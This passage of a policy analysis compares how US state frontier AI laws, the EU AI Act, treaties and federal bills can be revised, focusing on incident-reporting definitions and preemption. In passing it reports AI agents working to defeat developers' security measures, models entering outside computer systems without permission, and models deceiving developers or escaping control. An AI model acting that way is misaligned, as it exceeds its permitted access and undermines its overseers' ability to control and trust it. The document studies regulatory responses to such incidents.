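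Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test, under which developers would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. All of these incidents would probably qualify. But the test is vague, so a company would have to guess what officials would find surprising. Arnold and Llerena would keep the basic report short and let companies combine minor events in periodic reports. Those measures would reduce the work of filing extra reports out of caution, but they wouldn't clarify which events must be reported.

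### Does the law reach AI that does AI research?

Developers now use their own models to speed up AI research, and the models they use internally may be more capable than any they sell. SB 53 deals with this only indirectly, by requiring a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of that risk.

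The difficulty is again a definition, this time of catastrophic risk. SB 53 includes only risks involving weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes or escape from control, and doesn't list designing a better AI model. A developer could therefore argue that its research agents, however capable, create no risk that it has to assess. A regulator could reply that the definition also covers a developer's "development" of a model that materially contributes to a catastrophe, so the risk of building an uncontrollable successor counts. The regulator's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, but the text is ambiguous.

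A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies will have a reason to skip assessments, or do them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements. They also find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of these summaries, since the federal government is most likely to need them. California's law expressly lets officials forward incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but the same clause omits internal-use summaries. New York's new office may share its summaries with other government agencies.

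Automated research could also weaken the computing threshold. If AI agents found a training method that needed a tenth of the computing power, a developer could use 5 × 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as one that now takes 5 × 10^26. That model would be below the threshold in all three states.

In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer and colleagues listed the full automation of AI research among the problems California still had to address. They also said the state needed to make sure developers reported enough information about serious incidents.

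### What SB 53 provides for its own revision

After the OpenAI break-in, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". When Newsom signed the law, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the state's Department of Technology would recommend "appropriate updates to the law" every year. But the statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only requires the department to make recommendations on three definitions: a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can therefore propose a lower computing threshold as training becomes more efficient. The annual duty doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the part that failed in 2026.

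The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature is free to ignore them. New York's office will begin publishing recommendations a year later, but it may suggest changes to any part of the law. If each state follows its own recommendations, the two laws could easily diverge.

### Fixed and rolling references

A legislature can avoid rewriting its statute by referring to a text that somebody else maintains. A fixed reference adopts that text as it stood on a stated date, while a rolling reference adopts it including later amendments.

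The three states with frontier AI laws already use both methods for income tax. California's tax law follows the federal tax code as it stood on a particular date. For about ten years that date was 1 January 2015, until the legislature moved it to 1 January 2025. In the meantime, Californians had to track many differences between state and federal rules. New York and Illinois generally follow the federal code as Congress changes it. Their taxpayers have fewer differences to track, but a federal tax cut can reduce the states' revenue unless their legislatures opt out.

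For AI, a fixed reference would give companies certainty but go out of date like any other statute. A rolling reference could nearly eliminate the delay, as in the last row of the table, but it needs a good outside text, and one may not exist yet for the most severe AI risks. SB 53 contains a weak version of a rolling reference. It requires a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The clause has no date, so it can cover new standards as they appear, but a developer only has to describe its approach.

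The EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI show how long it can take to write the technical standards a law relies on. The AI Act sets general requirements for uses such as recruitment, and European standards bodies are supposed to write the technical details. By January 2026, only one of the seven main draft standards had completed public consultation, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The other six were confidential working drafts, and the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. Security researchers had published detailed lists of attacks on AI agents, but too late for the drafters of the cybersecurity standard to use them.

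The EU's legislators also tried to reduce the need for revision by writing broadly. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act defines an AI system by what it does, so that legislators would not have to update the definition for each new design. The definition covers agents, although the Act never uses "agent" as a legal category. But somebody has to work out what the general words require in each new case, and by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

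*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that laws set the limits and that numbered versions of a technical standard specify how companies report on their systems in machine-readable form. Engineers could then publish a new version without legislators having to amend the statute. However, the proposed label covers bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so it would have given officials little warning of the incidents of 2026.

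### Who would be making the law?

The main objection to rolling reference is that it gives part of a legislature's job to people its voters did not elect. If Singapore had adopted the Marine Insurance Act "as amended in the United Kingdom", it would have automatically received the 2015 reform, along with any later change the British Parliament made for purely British reasons.

On similar grounds, some American courts have struck down state laws that adopted future federal rules. New York's constitution has a clause letting the legislature follow future federal law when it defines taxable income, but there is no equivalent clause for AI safety. The think tank R Street made a related complaint about California Governor Newsom's 2026 order on the AI systems that the state buys. It objected that Newsom issued the order alone, whereas SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed, went through hearings, public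 testimony and votes.

Another problem with a private standards body is that frontier developers would probably supply many of the experts who write the standard, because they employ most of the people who understand the technology. Wasi and colleagues warn that established companies can capture a standard and use it to keep smaller rivals out. A developer could also try to keep an inconvenient test out of the next edition, which would be much less visible than lobbying against a bill.

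Defenders of rolling reference can point out that the legislature keeps the power to repeal it, and that courts in countries that copied the 1906 Act also imported changes without a vote when they followed new English judgments. But judges in Australia or Singapore chose which judgments to follow, whereas changes made through a rolling reference take effect without needing local approval. Marine insurers could also usually contract out of a rule they disliked, an option AI developers do not have.

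The objection is much stronger against some uses of rolling reference than others. An outside body takes little power from a legislature by changing the format of an incident report or the method of counting computing operations, but it takes a great deal by deciding which companies must report or which models they may release. A legislature could let technical changes apply automatically and require its own agency to approve the rest. But each approval would add to the delay, and states might approve different changes.

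### Agencies that can write rules

A local agency is easier to hold to account than a foreign or private body, and it can usually act faster than a legislature. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies a narrow power to refine what developers must report. New York's new office already has such a power, which extends to information about what happened after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office could probably require reports of break-ins during testing without a new statute.

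Neither California nor Illinois gave its agencies a general rulemaking power comparable to New York's. If New York's office wrote a good rule, the other two states would each have to pass a bill to match it. A rulemaking power in one state keeps that state's law up to date but makes the states' laws less uniform. This may not matter much to the public, because a developer that has to report an incident to New York has already done most of the work of reporting it to everyone else.

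Governor Newsom has used executive orders to begin revising California's AI rules. In September 2026 he told state agencies to prepare new AI safety plans, including a "kill switch" like the one in SB 1047 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security measures. Two months later the state announced its "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An order can set agencies to work quickly, but only the legislature can amend SB 53, and its 2026 session had ended on 31 August (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

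The White House acted within a day of hearing about Anthropic's use of government systems. Its AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". This duty is much broader than SB 53's because it doesn't depend on injury, deception or a billion-dollar loss. But the administration produced the rule so quickly partly by leaving out most of what would make it enforceable. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the duty or what the penalties would be. It also didn't define an incident.

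### The EU's power to move its threshold

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change some numbers in the law. Under Article 51, the Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold applies in all 27 countries at once. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough, so the Commission could deal with one unusually efficient model without changing the threshold for everyone.

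This answers much of the complaint about unelected lawmakers, because elected politicians can block a change before it takes effect. It also avoids the delays in the model, since no national parliament has to copy anything. But while the Commission can use this power to change which AI models have the extra duties, it can't use it to rewrite the Act's definition of a serious incident, so the power would not have helped much with a problem like California's. A country outside the EU that had copied the number 10^25 would have to change it separately.

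### Amendments that take effect unless governments object

Governments faced the same problem with the main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had accepted it. Governments agreed on several sets of amendments in the following years, but none received enough acceptances.

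The 1974 version reversed the default for most technical rules, so a government that does nothing is now treated as having agreed. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, an amendment counts as accepted on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the governments, or from governments whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used it to bring in new security rules for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004.

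Tacit acceptance normally takes at least eighteen months, so in the revision model, members would have the newest version only 22% of the time if revisions came at random about once a year. But they would all change on the same day, so their rules would always match unless some members objected. Developers could also plan for each change. For AI, eighteen months would still be a long time to wait for a better definition of an incident.

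Under tacit acceptance, individual governments can opt out of a new rule by objecting, and those that accept it may not enforce it. The bigger obstacle is that tacit acceptance needs a treaty in which governments agree in advance to be bound by later amendments. Frontier AI has no such treaty, and the United States and China did not even sign the voluntary Paris Call in November 2026.

### Recognising a federal standard

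California, New York and Illinois each included a clause that lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how the clauses work. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own requirement. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal text, in which case it complies with state law as long as it does so and violates state law if it doesn't.

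The clause covers only incident reports in California and New York, but Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and outside audits. If all three states designated the same federal rule, developers could follow that one text, and no legislature would have to amend its statute. Morrison Foerster says the clauses may also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly displaces the state laws.

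California's clause also answers part of the objection to rolling reference. The state must withdraw its recognition if the federal text no longer meets the conditions, so Congress or a federal agency could not use the clause to weaken California's reporting duty. But the clause does not require developers to follow a stricter federal rule. A developer that prefers the state's narrower definition can stay with it, and probably will if the federal rule demands more reports.

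The clause also works only if there is a federal standard to recognise, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Guidance documents can qualify, but the White House statement of October 2026 is too vague to replace a reporting law. If California designated it, a developer that chose to follow it could face state penalties for failing to comply, and few developers would volunteer for an undefined duty to disclose every incident "immediately". The clauses don't let one state recognise another's rules, so California could not use its clause to adopt a better definition from New York.

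### Frameworks that companies revise themselves

Companies can revise their own safety frameworks faster than any legislature or treaty body can act. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year. A company that discovered a new danger in March could add a safeguard to its framework by April, and the law would require it to follow the new text.

A company can weaken its framework just as quickly. The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds, according to KQED. SB 53 makes such changes visible but doesn't prevent them. Enforcement of the existing promises is also uncertain. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it launched a new coding model (Fortune, 2026). In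 August the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

A developer's framework could still fill the gap in the definition of an incident. Each large developer must already describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It could add a promise to tell the state within 72 hours whenever one of its models enters an outsider's computer system without permission. California's attorney general could then sue a developer that published this promise in its framework but failed to report. The three states would not have to amend their laws, but each developer would have to make the promise voluntarily and could later withdraw it by publishing a reason.

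## Is it better for every jurisdiction to have the same AI safety rules?

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident, and each would have to pass a bill to correct it. Congress could correct it for the whole country with one bill, but that bill might also forbid the states to demand more than Congress does. Americans have been arguing about this trade-off since 2025.

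### The case for one set of rules

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street, made the case for national rules to a House subcommittee in September 2025. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer, 2025), he counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country and argued that small companies would suffer most, because large ones can afford the paperwork.

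Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small firms. A filing that costs $200,000 a year takes 10% of the revenue of a company earning $2 million, but only 0.04% of the revenue of one earning $500 million. However, the main duties in the three frontier laws begin at $500 million in revenue. The confusing terms that Thierer lists, such as "high risk" AI and a "consequential decision", come from laws on automated decisions about things like jobs and loans, whereas the frontier laws share nearly all their definitions. Differences between state laws may well be expensive for small firms, but there is little evidence that they are for the few companies that train frontier models.

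Supporters also expect uniform rules to stop careless developers from escaping regulation by moving. Within the United States, moving may already be of little use. Thierer complains that one or two large states can impose their rules on the entire nation, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. A developer that moved from California to Nevada would gain little if it still wanted Californian customers. But a company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere doesn't have to deal with fifty rulebooks either, so Thierer's remaining objection is that Nevadans have no vote in California's elections. Developers could more realistically escape by moving abroad, and a common text would prevent that only if governments enforced it.

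A better reason for common rules is that they would give officials shared evidence. If every developer reported incidents to the same agency on the same terms, officials could compare companies and notice patterns. Thierer adds that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified information that federal officials have.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, opposes broad preemption but agrees that the states' powers are limited. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law gives no agency explicit power to decide what those are, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. These weaknesses are a reason to build a capable federal agency, but not to preempt the states' laws, because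 a federal agency could read the same reports that the states receive.

### The case for letting rules differ

CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" and thinks Congress should learn from their experiments. So far the experiments have mainly shown what a legislature will pass. For example, California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation. A politician who needs votes can learn something from that, but it doesn't show whether outside evaluation prevents accidents.

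State experiments may never show whether these laws prevent catastrophes. The same handful of companies operate under all three laws, so nobody can compare developers that have a duty with similar developers that don't. Catastrophes are also too rare to reveal a law's effect. An event that happens once a century on average has about a 90% chance of not happening in any given decade, even if the law does nothing to prevent it. States can still find out how much an audit costs, whether auditors catch broken promises, and whether a report that arrives within 72 hours is useful. Illinois should begin to produce such evidence in 2028 unless Congress stops it.

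Variation also limits the damage from a drafting mistake. Suppose each state's drafters have a 20% chance of overlooking a particular kind of incident. The chance that all three laws omit it is 20% if two states copy the third, but 0.8% if all three draft independently. A developer subject to all three laws has to comply with each of them, so one good definition is enough for some official to hear of the incident.

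The same arithmetic also counts against separate drafting. If each state also has a 20% chance of imposing a pointless duty, the chance that at least one of three independent states does so is 49%, and large developers would have to comply with it. Separate drafting therefore makes gaps less likely but needless burdens more likely. For companies with revenue in the billions, a needless report is probably a less serious mistake than a gap, but that is much less clear for a start-up. The states are also unlikely to make these mistakes independently, because the same companies and campaign groups advise legislators everywhere.

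Critics of uniformity also worry that an early consensus will settle on the weakest text, as New York's rewriting of its law suggests. Bullock argues that the state laws of 2025 and 2026 were meant to be built on, and that a federal law that prevented additions could lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework. But later texts are not always weaker. Illinois added an audit to California's text, and the federal proposals of 2026 would go further than Illinois.

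### Washington's attempts to override the states

The first major attempt to block state AI laws offered the states almost nothing in return. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium, which negotiators tried to cut to five years. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. New York and Illinois still completed their frontier AI laws.

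In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the administration considers AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, so it wants states not to regulate it. States would still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and would decide where data centres may be built and how their own agencies use AI.

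The clauses on federal incident-reporting rules in all three frontier laws suggest that state legislators accept a national standard in principle, but not one less strict than their own.

The companies do not all want the same thing. CSIS notes that Anthropic offered its transparency proposal for use "at the federal, state, or international level". In August 2026 OpenAI asked California for a tougher law, although it had once opposed the state's efforts. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups joined civil society and labour groups in opposing the next federal proposal.

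### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined preemption of state law with substantive federal duties. Bullock found that some of its transparency provisions, including the duty of large developers to publish a safety framework, were "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53.

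The draft also changed the rules it borrowed. It adopted California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, which would replace the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that an incident would no longer have to cause actual harm, but that the definition would leave out a model deceiving its developer. The draft dropped the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require. Each day of a violation would count as a separate violation, so a developer that published no framework for sixty days could owe $60 million. In California it might owe $1 million, if a court treated the lapse as one violation.

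The largest addition was a system of licensed auditors. Every large developer would have to hire one within a year and again every six months. The auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had kept its promises. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would issue the licences. Its funding would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential reports and help enforce the law, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

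In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt California's law on training data. Roll Call notes that the bill itself doesn't make this distinction. The training-data law is the best example of a burden on small firms, because it makes developers of every size publish summaries of their data.

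The draft would have preserved general laws, claims such as product liability, and rules on how people use AI once a company has released it. But Bullock thinks courts would read the preemption clause broadly, because they look at a law's effect as well as its wording. When federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, California banned the sale of certain meat instead, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses". A state law on chatbots could fail for the same reason if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. Bullock would accept preemption limited to the subjects the federal law covers.

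Others objected to preemption altogether. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Many safety groups wanted the duties without the preemption. The White House wanted the preemption more than the duties, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes it as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

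### The revised bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The table compares the draft with the bill. The description of the draft comes from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Trahan's office and from the Future of Privacy Forum, and the description of the bill comes from the office's July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
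|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditor every six months | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for the very largest |
| State rules displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
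| Preemption ends | After three years | No end date |
| Power to halt a model | None in the summary | Temporary emergency orders |

The spending test would close a gap in the state laws. A start-up that had earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be a large developer under the bill, but not in California, New York or Illinois. The bill also treats any "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. That provision would arguably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, though the bill's definitions do not explain the phrase.

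The narrower preemption persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to support the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed some of the changes but objected that preemption would begin at once, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support that concern. If it became law on 31 December 2026, preemption would begin that day, but large developers would not need a federal framework until 31 December 2027.

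The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also shows the risk of relying on one drafter. An official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. If the threshold became too high, only Congress could lower it, and states could not cover the missing models with a similar law of their own. Another clause defines an affiliate as a company connected to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, so the subsidiary's spending might not count towards the $1 billion, though a court might well read the clause more sensibly.

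The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### Common forms with stricter local duties

Congress could instead standardise the definitions and forms and let states add duties. Even Thierer suggests that, for subjects Congress leaves to the states, CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, help write common definitions. The June draft would have had the institute design a template for documenting AI models. The draft's preemption would have ended after three years, and its federal duties would then have become a minimum that states could exceed.

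This arrangement would keep most of the benefits of uniformity. A developer could describe an incident once and send the same form everywhere, and officials could compare reports from different companies. States could still experiment. If Illinois wanted to know whenever a model entered a third party's computer system without permission, it could add one question to the common form. This would add little work for developers, and other states could see whether the answers were useful.

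Audits would be harder to combine, because two states might want auditors to use different methods. The states could agree to accept a single audit that met both sets of requirements, but a developer would still have to meet the stricter set. Some duties might also conflict, for example if one state required a company to publish security details that another required it to keep secret. Congress would have to decide which rule prevailed.

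A mistake in a shared definition of an incident would spread, just as California's did. States should therefore be able to add to the definition, though each addition makes reports a little harder to compare. Small firms would need an exemption or a size threshold, because even a well-designed form costs them proportionately more.

A common minimum would not satisfy people who object to California setting national policy, because the strictest large state would still influence how companies behave everywhere, including in states whose voters prefer lighter rules. Congress could override a state duty that proved harmful, and by then it would have some evidence of the duty's effects.
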